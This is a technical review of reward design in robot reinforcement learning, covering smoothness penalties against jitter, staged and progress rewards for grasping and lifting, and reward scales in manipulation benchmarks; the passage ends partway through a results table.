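A policy trained in simulation often produces jitter, meaning that its output changes sharply from one control step to the next and the joint targets flick back and forth many times a second. Energy penalties discourage some of this, but most reward tables also include a penalty aimed directly at jitter. Since 2020, several groups have instead put the penalty in the loss used to train the network.

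### Where jitter comes from

Task terms measure the robot's motion but not the smoothness of its motor commands. A policy can therefore earn the full tracking reward while its joint targets jump rapidly back and forth, as long as the body's inertia averages out the jumps.

Extreme commands can be optimal. The fastest way to move a joint with limited torque to a new position is full torque forwards, then full torque backwards. But policies also learn to switch between extremes when it doesn't help. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, built a toy problem in which the policy observes its distance from a goal, and the best action equals that distance. The trained policies behaved almost like an on-off switch and oscillated around the goal. The team suspects that oscillation learned early in training is a local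 optimum.

*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) attributes jitter to exploration. Training adds random noise to the actions, some of the resulting high-frequency signals happen to earn high rewards, and the policy learns to reproduce them. The trained network's output then changes a lot in response to small changes in its input, such as those that sensor noise constantly causes on a real robot.

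Simulated motors can hide the problem with jittery commands by following changes that are too fast for real motors. A real motor lags behind, and the policy may respond to the unexpected motion with another sharp correction.

Jitter wastes power, heats motors and wears out parts. Mysore and colleagues tested Neuroflight, a neural network that controls a drone's rotation and was trained with a reward heavily engineered for smoothness. In flight, the drone still drew 22.87 amps on average, compared with 8.07 under a conventional feedback controller. The jitter could overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable. In a walking robot, jitter can make the feet chatter on the ground.

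### First and second differences

The usual remedy is the action-rate penalty, which sums the squared first difference of the policy's output over the joints:

Σ (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)²

Some rewards also penalise the second difference, which measures how much the change itself changes:

Σ (aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂)²

Suppose a policy runs at 50 Hz. The table compares two cases for one joint target, which either follows a smooth 2 Hz stride with an amplitude of 0.4 radians or alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 radians at every step. The table's values are illustrative averages per step.

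| Motion of the target | Squared first difference | Squared second difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stride | 0.0050 | 0.00032 |
| Jitter | 0.040 | 0.16 |
| Jitter divided by stride | 8 | about 500 |

The stride is four times as large as the jitter, but its target moves at most about 0.1 radians per time step, while the jittering target moves 0.2 radians every time step. The second difference separates the two far better because the stride changes direction gradually.

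Even so, the penalty may be too small to matter. With a weight of 0.01, as in the reward of Yang and colleagues, jitter in all twelve joints lowers the reward by 12 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0048 per step. With the usual tracking kernel, a velocity error of only 0.035 metres per second lowers it by about the same amount. If jitter removes a larger error, the policy receives more reward by jittering.

Raising the weight also increases the penalty on useful motion. At the weight of 0.25 that Rudin and colleagues used, the penalty per step is 0.12 for the jitter and 0.015 for the stride. A second-difference penalty scaled to give the same 0.12 for the jitter would give only about 0.0002 for the stride.

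### Penalising the network instead of the motion

A penalty in the reward affects the policy only indirectly. Smoother actions have to be sampled by chance, and the resulting improvement in return has to be distinguishable from the effects of everything else that changed. The penalty also applies to the exploration noise. Xie and colleagues add noise with a variance of 0.01 to each joint target. If the noise is independent from step to step, it adds 0.02 to the expected squared first difference for each joint, four times as much as the stride adds in the example.

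The right weight also depends on the motion. Xie and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to imitate recorded movements, with a reward of at most 1 before the penalty. With an action-rate weight of 0.01, walking was as jittery as with no penalty. A weight of 1 made walking smooth, but with that weight the humanoid failed to learn a backflip.

The alternative is to regularise the policy by adding a smoothness loss to the quantity the optimiser minimises. The training software can calculate directly how each network parameter affects this loss, so training doesn't rely on trial and error to make the policy smooth. The designer still has to choose a weight for the loss.

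Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), the method of Mysore and colleagues, uses two such losses. If π(s) is the policy's output for state s, they are

temporal loss = ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖

spatial loss = ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄)‖

where s̄ is a copy of sₜ with random noise added. The temporal loss asks for similar outputs at successive steps. The spatial loss asks for similar outputs in similar states, whether or not the robot moves from one to the other.

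The team tested both on the drone. Their smoothness score weights each frequency in the motor commands by its amplitude, so lower is smoother.

| Controller | Tracking error in flight (degrees/s) | Current (A) | Score in simulation (×1,000) | Score in flight (×1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.3 |
| Temporal loss only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
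| Spatial loss only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

CAPS used almost 80 per cent less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79 per cent larger. The CAPS policies also had a simpler reward, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the losses. A comparison in simulation isolated that effect by using the same tracking-only reward for CAPS and ordinary PPO. CAPS greatly reduced the motor oscillation while tracking about as well as PPO.

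### Keeping fast but steady motion

CAPS penalises any change in output, including changes that the task needs. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with Grad-CAPS, which penalises the second difference. For example, an output that rises by 15 and then by 10 has the same temporal loss in CAPS as one that rises by 15 and then falls by 10. The second difference has a magnitude of 5 for the steady rise and 25 for the zigzag.

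They then divide by the total displacement over the two steps, which is 25 for the rise and 5 for the zigzag. The loss becomes 0.2 for the rise and 5 for the zigzag. Without this division, the policy could still reduce the loss by making every movement smaller. To avoid dividing by almost zero, the final version limits the scaling factor with a tanh function. The limit has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. When the displacement is well below 1, as it usually is for joint targets in radians over two steps, the factor is close to 1 and the loss is almost the plain second difference.

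In a test where the policy had to follow a cosine wave, CAPS had the smallest changes in output (0.09 on average, against 0.29 without smoothing) but the worst score for following the wave (−20.7, against −16.6 without smoothing). Grad-CAPS had intermediate changes in output (0.17) and the best score for following the wave (−14.2). On DeepMind Control's simulated walker, a standard benchmark, Grad-CAPS scored 561, compared with 559 without smoothing and 498 with CAPS. Its drawback is that training has to keep three successive states together instead of two.

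The locally Lipschitz continuous constraint (L2C2) is designed to avoid over-smoothing in another way. A function is Lipschitz continuous if the change in its output is never more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. L2C2 encourages this only near the states that the robot visits. It picks a random state that differs from the current one, in each input, by no more than the next state does. It then penalises the difference between the policy's outputs at the current and random states, divided by the distance between those states.

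The original L2C2 often smooths very little. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, trace this to three details (Kobayashi also designed the original):

- The distance is the largest change in any single input. With 45 inputs, it averages 98 per cent of its maximum, so nearly every sample gets the lowest weight. The redesign raises the distance to a power that depends on the number of inputs.
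- The measure of difference between the outputs levels off at 1, so the loss provides almost no gradient exactly where the policy reacts most strongly. They replace it with a version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit.
- Averaging over the batch treats all states alike. The redesign gives more weight to the states with the largest losses.

The redesigned loss made motion smoother in all six combinations of three benchmark tasks and two learning algorithms, with twenty seeds each, and improved task performance in five. A Unitree Go2 quadruped was also trained with and without the loss, keeping the reward's own smoothness terms in both cases. Over ten trials on the real robot, the policy trained with the loss tracked commands about as well as the one trained without it, moved more smoothly and did less work at the joints. In a video with sudden sideways commands at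 double speed, the policy trained without the loss fell, while the other kept its balance. On Ant, a simulated task that rewards speed, stronger smoothing reduced the return.

### Lipschitz-constrained policies and the action Jacobian

The policy's Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, describes how sensitive the policy is to small changes in input. If J is large, a little sensor noise moves the joint targets a lot.

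Chen and colleagues introduced Lipschitz-constrained policies for humanoid walking. Their method penalises the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action with respect to the policy's input. Xie and colleagues write the penalty as

‖Jᵀ(a − ā)‖²

where a is the action taken and ā is the policy's average output. Each sample therefore measures J in only one direction, the direction of that step's exploration noise. The method needs second derivatives, which slow training down.

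Xie and colleagues instead penalise the whole Jacobian by adding 10‖J‖² to PPO's loss. With an ordinary network, the penalty made each iteration take about 1.5 times as long and almost doubled the number of iterations needed, so training took about three times as long. To avoid this, they designed a network that takes only the reference motion as input and outputs a matrix K and a vector k. The action is the reference joint angles plus Ks + k, where s is the robot's state. The Jacobian is therefore K, and the penalty adds almost no computation. This design needs a reference motion, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary velocity-tracking policy.

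The table shows the percentage of the policy's output energy above 10 Hz, roughly the limit of human motor control, averaged over three seeds.

| Training method | Walking | Backflip | Table-tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 8.8 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| Action-rate weight 0.01 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| Action-rate weight 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Action-rate weight 1 | 1.5 | failed | 0.5 |
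| Lipschitz-constrained | 9.5 | 33.5 | 21.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Jacobian penalty, linear network | 0.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

The Jacobian penalty worked on all three motions with a single weight, but an action-rate weight of 0.1 was smoother on the backflip. Xie and colleagues point out that their penalty covers the policy's sensitivity to the state but not change over time. During a backflip, the state changes so fast that even an insensitive policy can produce rapid changes in output.

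The poor result for Lipschitz-constrained policies may be partly due to the weight. The exploration noise has a variance of 0.01, so the formula above averages a hundredth of ‖J‖², yet both penalties had a weight of 10. Kobayashi and Yamanaka also found that the method didn't reliably smooth their benchmark policies. Both tests come from teams with a competing method, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the Lipschitz constraint has been effective for locomotion.

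### Smooth in time, or insensitive to noise?

A policy can be smooth in simulation and still react strongly to sensor noise. Suppose a joint target is 0.1x + 10y, where x changes slowly during a stride and y stays at zero in simulation. The output is smooth, so a temporal penalty does not reduce the coefficient on y. On the robot, noise of ±0.01 in y moves the target by ±0.1 radians, as much as the jitter in the earlier example.

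Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, express the distinction as a bound. If the policy observes the state s plus noise ε, its output a changes at a rate of at most

‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J · ds/dt‖ + ‖J‖ · ‖dε/dt‖

The first part depends on the Jacobian only in the direction the robot is moving. The second part depends on the Jacobian's overall size, because noise can point in any direction. Temporal losses reduce the first part, while spatial losses and Jacobian penalties reduce both.

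Most earlier work therefore assumed that a temporal loss can't protect against noise. Ahn and colleagues prove that it gives some protection. Suppose two different states can lead to the same next state. The temporal loss pulls the policy's outputs in both states towards its output in the next state, and so towards each other. With squared differences, the average gap between the two outputs is at most twice the average temporal loss. The proof covers only states that share a next state. Ahn and colleagues hypothesize that nearby states usually do, and they tested this by adding noise to the inputs of trained policies.

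Their method, CATS, uses only the temporal loss and increases its weight during training. On five benchmark tasks with two algorithms, it reduced the smoothness score by 63 per cent on average without significantly lowering the return. Its policies were about as insensitive to noise as those from several methods with spatial losses, except on one task with one algorithm. When the team increased the weights to force very smooth output, the temporal loss preserved much more of the return than the spatial loss did. CATS added 19.8 per cent to training time. However, the team tuned CATS for these tasks, while most of the other methods used settings from earlier work.

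On a real Franka arm, each method had to hold the gripper within 10 centimetres of a target for one second. All of them succeeded every time in simulation, but on the arm ordinary PPO succeeded at 8 per cent of 36 targets, CAPS at 50 per cent and CATS at 72 per cent. When the arm had to place a cube, PPO succeeded in four of ten attempts, CAPS in six and CATS in five, which is too close to rank the methods. Ahn and colleagues left out smoothness rewards and domain randomisation, so the ordinary policy was less prepared for hardware than usual.

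The drone tests of Mysore and colleagues give more support to a spatial loss. Policies trained with only the temporal loss were about seven times rougher in flight than those trained with both losses. The two results are compatible because the protection depends on which states lead to the same next state, which differs between robots. Together, they mean that a smooth action plot from simulation is weak evidence that a policy will tolerate sensor noise.

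### Filters and delay

A filter smooths the policy's output after the network computes it. The simplest kind averages each new target with the previous filtered target. With equal weights, it would reduce the ±0.1-radian jitter in the example to ±0.033 and delay slow movements by one control step, or 20 milliseconds at 50 Hz. If the new target gets a weight of 20 per cent, the jitter falls to ±0.011, but the delay grows to 80 milliseconds and the 2 Hz stride loses a third of its amplitude.

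Adding a filter after training can also destabilise the robot, because the policy learned to control a system without the filter's delay. When Mysore and colleagues filtered a trained policy on a toy problem, two filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. Training with the filter can also fail if the policy can't observe its own recent outputs and states, because the same action in response to the same observation can then lead to different results. Adding this history to the policy's inputs let them train with a filter on simple tasks, but not on the drone.

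Bohlinger and colleagues needed a filter because their quadruped learned on hardware, and early exploration noise shook it so much that its velocity estimates became inaccurate. A low-pass filter led to fewer falls during training but a lower return than no filter. As a compromise, they chose the One-Euro filter, which smooths slow movements and lets fast ones through.

### Smoothness against success

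Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Residuals*, measured the trade-off in Square, a simulated manipulation task in which an arm fits a square nut over a peg. Their starting policy, trained on human demonstrations, succeeded in 37.3 per cent of 150 layouts. Policy Decorator, an existing method, improves such a policy by learning corrections to its actions. The table shows the effect of smoothing these corrections. The researchers measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, at the gripper in successful attempts.

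| Method | Success | Mean jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections, no smoothing | 90.7% | 32.3 |
| Corrections, averaging filters | 88.7–90.0% | 27.5–28.4 |
| Corrections, weak CAPS | 96.0% | 29.7 |
| Corrections, strong CAPS | 73.3% | 19.2 |
| Method of Yu and colleagues | 98.7% | 19.7 |

The filters average the last four actions, with more weight on recent ones. Their delay, calculated from the weights and the control step of 0.05 seconds, is 45 to 68 milliseconds. The delay did little harm here, but the filters reduced jerk by only 12 to 15 per cent.

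Weak CAPS improved both success and smoothness. Strong CAPS cut jerk by 41 per cent, but the arm then failed in more than a quarter of the layouts. The method of Yu and colleagues had similar jerk and almost always succeeded. It has no smoothness penalty and instead adjusts a few numbers, usually 8 to 32, inside the original network, which still generates the movement. The corrections therefore change what the arm does without adding noise directly to each command. The method needs a pretrained policy that can already produce the necessary movements, so it can't replace a smoothness penalty for a robot that learns to walk from scratch.

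The team tried only two CAPS settings. The stronger one used ten times the temporal weight, fifty times the spatial weight, and twice the noise in the spatial loss. An intermediate setting may do better than either. The large spatial weight may also explain much of the drop in success, since Ahn and colleagues found that strong spatial smoothing reduces return more than temporal smoothing does. Neither study tested this on the Square task.

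## Distance and stage rewards for reaching, grasping and lifting

A walking robot can earn some task reward from its first step, but an arm that has to pick up a block and put it somewhere else must get several movements right in sequence before it earns any. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated arm 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only the finished stack, training made no progress. Designers therefore add reward terms for the earlier stages.

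The table shows a pick-and-place reward made up of the usual parts. The sizes of the first three parts come from the Lift task in robosuite, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. The sizes of the last two are illustrative.

| Part | Reward per step | Condition | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-to-block distance, d | 1 − tanh(10d) | none | 1 |
| Grasp | 0.25 | gripper holds the block | 1.25 |
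| Lift | 1 | block is off the table | 2.25 |
| Block-to-goal distance, g | 1 − tanh(10g) | block is off the table | 3.25 |
| Success | total becomes 5 | block rests at the goal, gripper has let go | 5 |

The success reward replaces the other terms because the robot loses the grasp and lift rewards when it lets go of the block. If success only added 1, a robot that put the block down would earn less than one that held it just above the goal.

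### The shape of the distance term

The simplest distance term is −d. UniROS, a software framework for robot learning, uses it in its pick-and-place task. The *grasp_reward* in BEHAVIOR, a Stanford benchmark, uses an exponential of the distance, and several lifting tasks use 1 − tanh(10d). The table gives the slope of each shape at four distances, in reward per centimetre of approach. The formulas take distances in metres, and every weight is 1. The last column is for the tracking kernel from walking rewards, with σ = 0.01.

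| Distance | −d | 1 − tanh(10d) | exp(−10d) | exp(−d²/0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.0007 | almost 0 |
| 20 cm | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 5 cm | 0.01 | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.078 |
| 1 cm | 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.020 |

A negative distance reward has the same slope at every distance. The tanh shape is about ten times steeper near contact, where a gripper needs precision, but it is almost flat at half a metre, so a small penalty on motion can outweigh the reward gained by moving closer. The plain exponential keeps more of its slope at long range. The tracking kernel flattens at the target, so the hand loses little reward by stopping a centimetre away.

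A designer can widen the tanh shape to 1 − tanh(2d). This raises the slope at 50 centimetres to 0.008 per centimetre but cuts it to 0.02 per centimetre near contact, so combining a wide term with a narrow one may work better than using either alone.

Some reaching rewards stop increasing once the gripper is close enough to its target. *SKILLS* (Vezzani, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) gives the full reward within 5.5 centimetres horizontally and 2 centimetres vertically. The cubes are 4 centimetres wide, and the gripper only has to be near enough to close around one.

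An arm trained with a distance term can also learn to ignore the target. In *Reinforcement Learning for Solving Robotic Reaching Tasks in the Neurorobotics Platform*, Szép, Lauenburg and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated arm to reach a randomly placed cylinder in a single movement. The reward was the negative distance to the cylinder, or 1 on success. One algorithm, TD3, learned to put the hand in the middle of the table wherever the cylinder stood, and another settled on a few positions near the centre. The middle has the smallest average distance to a random target, so a policy that hasn't learned to use the target's position does best there. For TD3, the team made the task easier by moving only three of the arm's joints and restricting their range.

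### Ordering the stages

In a staged reward, each later term applies only when a condition is met. If the condition is poorly chosen, the robot may earn a later term without completing the earlier stage. In SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for the simulator that ManiSkill runs on, the lifting term is the block's height gain divided by 2 centimetres. The formula doesn't check for a grasp, so the robot can also earn the term briefly by knocking the block into the air. The lifting term in MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube* counts only when the cube is above 4 centimetres and the hand is within 5 centimetres of it.

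Each stage also has to earn more than the best the robot can get by staying in the stage before. Popov and colleagues' final reward follows this rule:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hand approaches the brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Held brick approaches the other brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks are stacked | 1 |

When the reward was reduced to terms for grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a fixed reward for having the fingers near the brick sped up grasping, but the arm still didn't learn to stack. The arm learned the whole task from the normal starting position only when the reward included both smooth distance terms.

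Even with the stages in the right order, the reward can dip between them. In one of the team's earlier designs, the arm would not stack because it would lose the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. Suppose holding the brick earns 0.5 a step, releasing it takes ten steps that earn nothing, and a finished stack earns 1 a step. The arm gives up 5 in reward during the release and needs another ten steps with the finished stack to make up for it. A policy that often fumbles the release will usually earn less by trying to stack than by holding the brick.

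UniROS may have a dip of this kind. Its distance term first measures how far the cube is from a point 15 centimetres above its starting position, then switches to the final goal once the cube has been lifted. If the final goal is 30 centimetres away, completing the lift lowers the term from about 0 to −0.3 before weighting. The formula therefore suggests that a policy might hold the cube just short of the lift target unless a bonus offsets the drop, though UniROS does not report this failure.

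*Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* (Li, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) gives each stage its own reward and adds one-off rewards and penalties for moving between stages. In the approach stage, the policy can move the hand but not the fingers. Reaching the object earns a bonus and starts the grasping stage, which can end only in success, failure or the object being out of reach, so the robot can't go back to collect the bonus again. The method succeeded in 95 per cent of 1,000 simulated grasps and 83.3 per cent of 60 grasps on a real robot. These figures don't show how much the staged reward contributed, because the method also changes the available actions.

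### The flipped brick

Popov and colleagues ran into two other failures while designing their reward. The reaching and grasping terms sometimes led to a grip unsuitable for stacking. In another version, the arm flipped the brick instead of lifting it, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick.

The paper doesn't specify which point on the brick it measures height from, but a point on the underside would explain the behaviour. For example, with a 4-centimetre cube and a 3-centimetre threshold, turning the cube upside down raises its original underside to 4 centimetres, which counts as a lift, while its centre stays at 2 centimetres. The team had assumed that the brick could be 3 centimetres up only if the arm was holding it, but this is true only if the measured point can't rise while the brick stays on the table.

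### The hovering trap

A robot can also get stuck beside the block even when every reward term works as written. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020), by Luo, Dong and colleagues, uses a lifting reward based on robosuite's. The arm earns 1 − tanh(10d) per step while reaching for a block at distance d, 1 once it has grasped the block, and 2.25 once it has lifted it. An arm that hovers with its gripper centred on the block earns almost 1 per step, nearly as much as it would for grasping the block.

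The table compares hovering with an immediate lift. Luo and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9, and the 0.99 value is illustrative. Both columns assume no time limit.

| Behaviour | Return, discount 0.9 | Return, discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers forever | 10 | 100 |
| Lifts, and the episode ends | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Lifts, and the episode continues | 22.5 | 225 |

If lifting ends the episode, hovering is the better policy unless, at a discount of 0.99, the designer adds a success bonus of more than 97.75 to the 2.25 for lifting. If the episode continues and the robot earns the lifting reward for as long as it holds the block up, lifting is the better policy. Robosuite's episodes run for a fixed number of steps, so lifting doesn't end them. Luo and colleagues' episodes must also continue after a lift, because their best policies scored about 350 in 200 steps.

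A negative distance reward avoids this problem because the robot receives a small penalty for each step it hovers, and success stops the penalties. But it can instead encourage the robot to end the episode early without succeeding, since any termination also stops the penalties, as falling does in walking tasks.

Hovering can still yield more reward than trying to lift while the policy is learning. Suppose a failed grasp knocks the block out of reach, after which the robot earns about 0. Trying to lift then has the higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than 1/2.25 = 44 per cent of the time. MotrixLab gives approaching a weight of 1.5 and lifting a weight of 30, which lowers the threshold to 1.5/31.5, or about 5 per cent. Real failures often lose less reward than this, because the arm can try again.

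In Luo and colleagues' reward, closing the gripper adds nothing until the block rises, because hovering in the ideal position already earns as much as grasping the block. Robosuite adds 0.25 for a grasp, so the policy is rewarded for closing the gripper before it lifts the block.

A user on NVIDIA's developer forum described similar behaviour in *RL Lift env can't train successfully*. After the user replaced the standard robot in a lifting task with another, the new arm moved close to the object but never picked it up. The user had also changed the object's starting positions and removed a reward term, so the balance of the reward may not be the cause.

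### Paying only for progress

Hovering earns nothing if the reward depends on the change in distance instead of the distance itself. But if the designer rewards every approach and doesn't penalise retreat, the robot can earn more by moving back and forth. Suppose a hand starts 30 centimetres from a block and earns 1 per metre of approach. Going straight to the block earns 0.3, while swinging 10 centimetres away and back twenty times earns 2.

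Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dex-One2Many*, reward only a new smallest distance. If d* is the smallest distance so far in the episode, the reward at each step is

max(d* − d, 0)

The hand in the example can then get at most 0.3 from this term, however it moves. Another remedy is to assign each state a potential Φ and add a reward of γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). This penalizes the robot for moving away, and it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if the potential is zero when an episode ends.

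With the best-distance reward, a hand that touches the block and then knocks it away earns nothing for going after it, because d* is already close to 0. The reward also depends on the history of the episode, so the same position can earn a reward on one visit and none on the next. This makes the return harder for the critic to predict unless it receives d* as an input.

Lee and colleagues combine this reward with other terms. The robot receives rewards for the later stages only while it holds the object, meaning that at least two fingers touch it, the grip is stable, and the object is more than 5 centimetres above its starting height. The robot still receives the grasp reward at every step. If success ends the episode, the success bonus must therefore exceed the reward the robot would get by continuing to hold the object, for the same reason as in the hovering trap.

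Policies for a robot arm with a 20-joint hand learned five tasks, each from a single video of a person. On the real robot, they succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts from positions not shown in the video. This success can't be attributed to the progress reward alone, because the method also starts training episodes at every stage of the task, using 10,000 checked states per stage.

### Easier starts and a switch to sparse reward

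Starting some episodes partway through the task can replace some of the reward terms. When Popov and colleagues sometimes started with the brick already in the gripper, a few policies learned the full task with rewards only for grasping and stacking. They then started episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack. All the policies learned the task within a million steps using only the reward for a finished stack, while the full staged reward had taken up to ten million steps from the normal start. This second method needs a working controller or a human demonstrator.

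Luo and colleagues start with a dense reward and switch to a sparser one after a set number of episodes. Their simulated arm estimates the block's position from a camera image, with an average error of 1.4 centimetres. An error of that size moves the peak of the distance reward away from the block's centre, so a perfectly placed gripper scores about 0.86 instead of 1. The sparser reward gives 1 for touching the block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it, without using the estimated distance.

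| Training reward | Success at lifting |
|---|---|
| Dense, estimated position | 65% |
| Sparser throughout | 60% |
| Dense, then sparser | 99% |
| Dense, true position | 99% |

The last row suggests that the switch helped by removing the error in the reward. If the simulator provides the true position, as it usually can, this experiment gives no reason to switch. Each version had only three training seeds, and the results varied widely for the two least successful versions. The team didn't test the policies on a real arm.

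In a simpler reaching task, the researchers rotated the camera by 10 degrees without retraining the position estimator. Success with the sparse reward alone fell from 95 to 33 per cent. Policies trained with the switch still succeeded almost every time, because the dense phase had already brought the hand close enough to find the sparse reward.

### When a benchmark changes its reward

Benchmarks use different scales for the same kind of task. Robosuite divides its Lift reward by 2.25, so the maximum is 1 by default. Hovering perfectly then earns 0.44, and grasping earns up to 0.56. In its Door task, reaching for the handle and turning it earn up to 0.25 each, and opening the door earns 1. SAPIEN's formula for the lifting term has no upper limit, so holding a block 10 centimetres up earns 5.

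Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm, has had two sets of rewards. The original designers wrote a reward for pick-and-place and adapted it to the other tasks. This version gives about 1,200 per step when pick-and-place succeeds. V2 later replaced it without clear documentation and keeps every task's reward between 0 and 10. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers then compared algorithms trained on different versions.

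They retrained several algorithms with both versions. The table shows success rates on ten tasks, with a single policy trained on all ten. The published figures come from the paper that introduced MOORE, one of the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Published | Retrained on V1 | Retrained on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

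MOORE's published score is 17 points higher than Soft Modularization's, but Soft Modularization is slightly ahead when both use the V2 reward. Soft Modularization's published score is almost the same as its V1 result, so most of MOORE's published lead probably came from the reward version. On the full set of 50 tasks, MOORE leads by 12 points in the published results but trails by half a point when both use V2. Some differences also come from the implementation, since PaCo's retrained score is 12 points below its published one even on V2.

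All the multi-task algorithms did better on V2. McLean and colleagues think this is because the critic can predict returns more accurately when every task has a similar scale. A 10 per cent error is 120 on a reward of 1,200 but 1 on a reward of 10. The usual training loss squares these errors, so the first counts 14,400 times as much as the second, and one task can dominate the critic's training. The critic's loss was much lower on V2. But V2 also changed the shape of the rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

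The reward version mattered less for algorithms that learn to adapt to new tasks. One of them, MAML, did about equally well with both versions. McLean and colleagues suggest this is because these algorithms estimate returns with a simple linear fit instead of a neural network trained step by step.

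## Rewards for multi-fingered hands

A parallel gripper can only open and close, so once a distance term has brought it to a block, the policy can easily find the closing motion by chance. The Allegro Hand, a four-fingered robot hand common in research, has 16 joints and can get close to an object with a fist, the backs of its fingers or a flat palm resting on top. A distance term can score all of these poses as highly as a grip, but few of them hold the object and even fewer can turn it.

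Rewards for hands therefore measure something closer to the task. If the object starts in the hand, the reward can measure how the object moves. If the hand has to pick it up first, the reward often measures contact as well.

### Turning a block in the hand

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker et al., OpenAI, 2018) trained a policy in simulation to turn a block to a target orientation with the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints. Each time the block came close enough, the hand got a new target. The team then ran the policy on a real hand.

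Any two orientations differ by a single turn about some axis, so one angle d, between 0 and π radians, measures the whole error. The reward at each step is the reduction in that angle:

r = d(before) − d(after)

The reward also adds 5 when the hand reaches a target and subtracts 20 when it drops the block. As with the progress rewards for reaching tasks, rocking the block back and forth earns no net reward before discounting, and holding it still just short of the target earns nothing either.

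The angle doesn't depend on where the block is, so it can shrink while the block slides off the palm. The drop penalty discourages this, but it also affects how much risk is worth taking. A successful quarter turn earns at most about 6.6 (1.6 for the angle and 5 for the target). If a failed attempt earns nothing before the drop, one attempt beats holding still only when the chance of a drop is below 6.6/(6.6 + 20), or about 25 per cent. With a penalty of 200, the limit would be about 3 per cent, and a policy that drops the block more often than that early in training might learn to keep the fingers still. These limits are illustrative and leave out later targets, which a drop also forfeits.

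Over ten trials on the real hand, the policy reached an average of 18.8 targets in a row, with a median of 13. A trial ended after a drop, 80 seconds without reaching a target, or 50 targets. A policy trained without randomising the simulator had a median of 0, so the reward alone didn't produce this result.

The hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down. The team trained another policy with that wrist joint locked, which raised the average to 26.4 and the median to 28.5. The size of the gain is uncertain because each policy had only ten trials, and the robot kept breaking, so the trials took place at different times. Still, locking the joint reduced a problem that the drop penalty had not solved.

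### DeXtreme's longer reward

*DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire et al., 2022) repeated the task with an Allegro Hand, which costs about a tenth as much as the Shadow Hand. It used a 6.5-centimetre cube and three ordinary cameras. The table lists its reward terms, and the last column illustrates one control step, at 30 steps a second.

| Term | Formula | Weight | Example and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1/(d + 0.1) | 1 | 0.2 rad from the target: 3.3 |
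| Position | distance from a fixed point | −10 | 2 cm away: −0.2 |
| Action size | sum of squared actions | −0.001 | 0.5 per joint: −0.004 |
| Action rate | sum of squared changes in joint target | −0.25 | 0.1 rad per joint: −0.04 |
| Joint speed | sum of squared joint speeds | −0.003 | 2 rad/s per joint: −0.19 |
| Target reached | d below 0.1 rad | 250 | 250, once per target |

The position term keeps the cube in the hand, and the table has no drop penalty. If a drop ends the episode, a separate penalty would probably add little, because the policy would already lose its future bonuses. At the paper's discount factor of 0.998, those bonuses would total about 2,000 for a policy that reaches a target every two seconds.

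Unlike OpenAI's reward, the rotation term rewards the hand at every step for keeping the cube near the target. A hand that holds the cube just outside the 0.1-radian threshold receives almost 5 per step. A hand that steadily turns the cube from 2 radians away averages about 5.4 per step, including the bonus, if each turn takes two seconds, but only 3.3 if each takes four. A slow policy could therefore receive more reward by hovering near the target than by finishing the turn. This follows from the formula, and Handa and colleagues don't report such hovering. Some of their policies did get stuck with the cube in one position, but the researchers attribute this to too little variety in the simulator settings.

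The next table compares results on the real hands. Both teams counted a target as reached when the error was below 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees. Each row covers ten trials.

| Hand and sensing | Mean targets in a row | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, motion capture | 18.8 | 13 | 50 (limit) |
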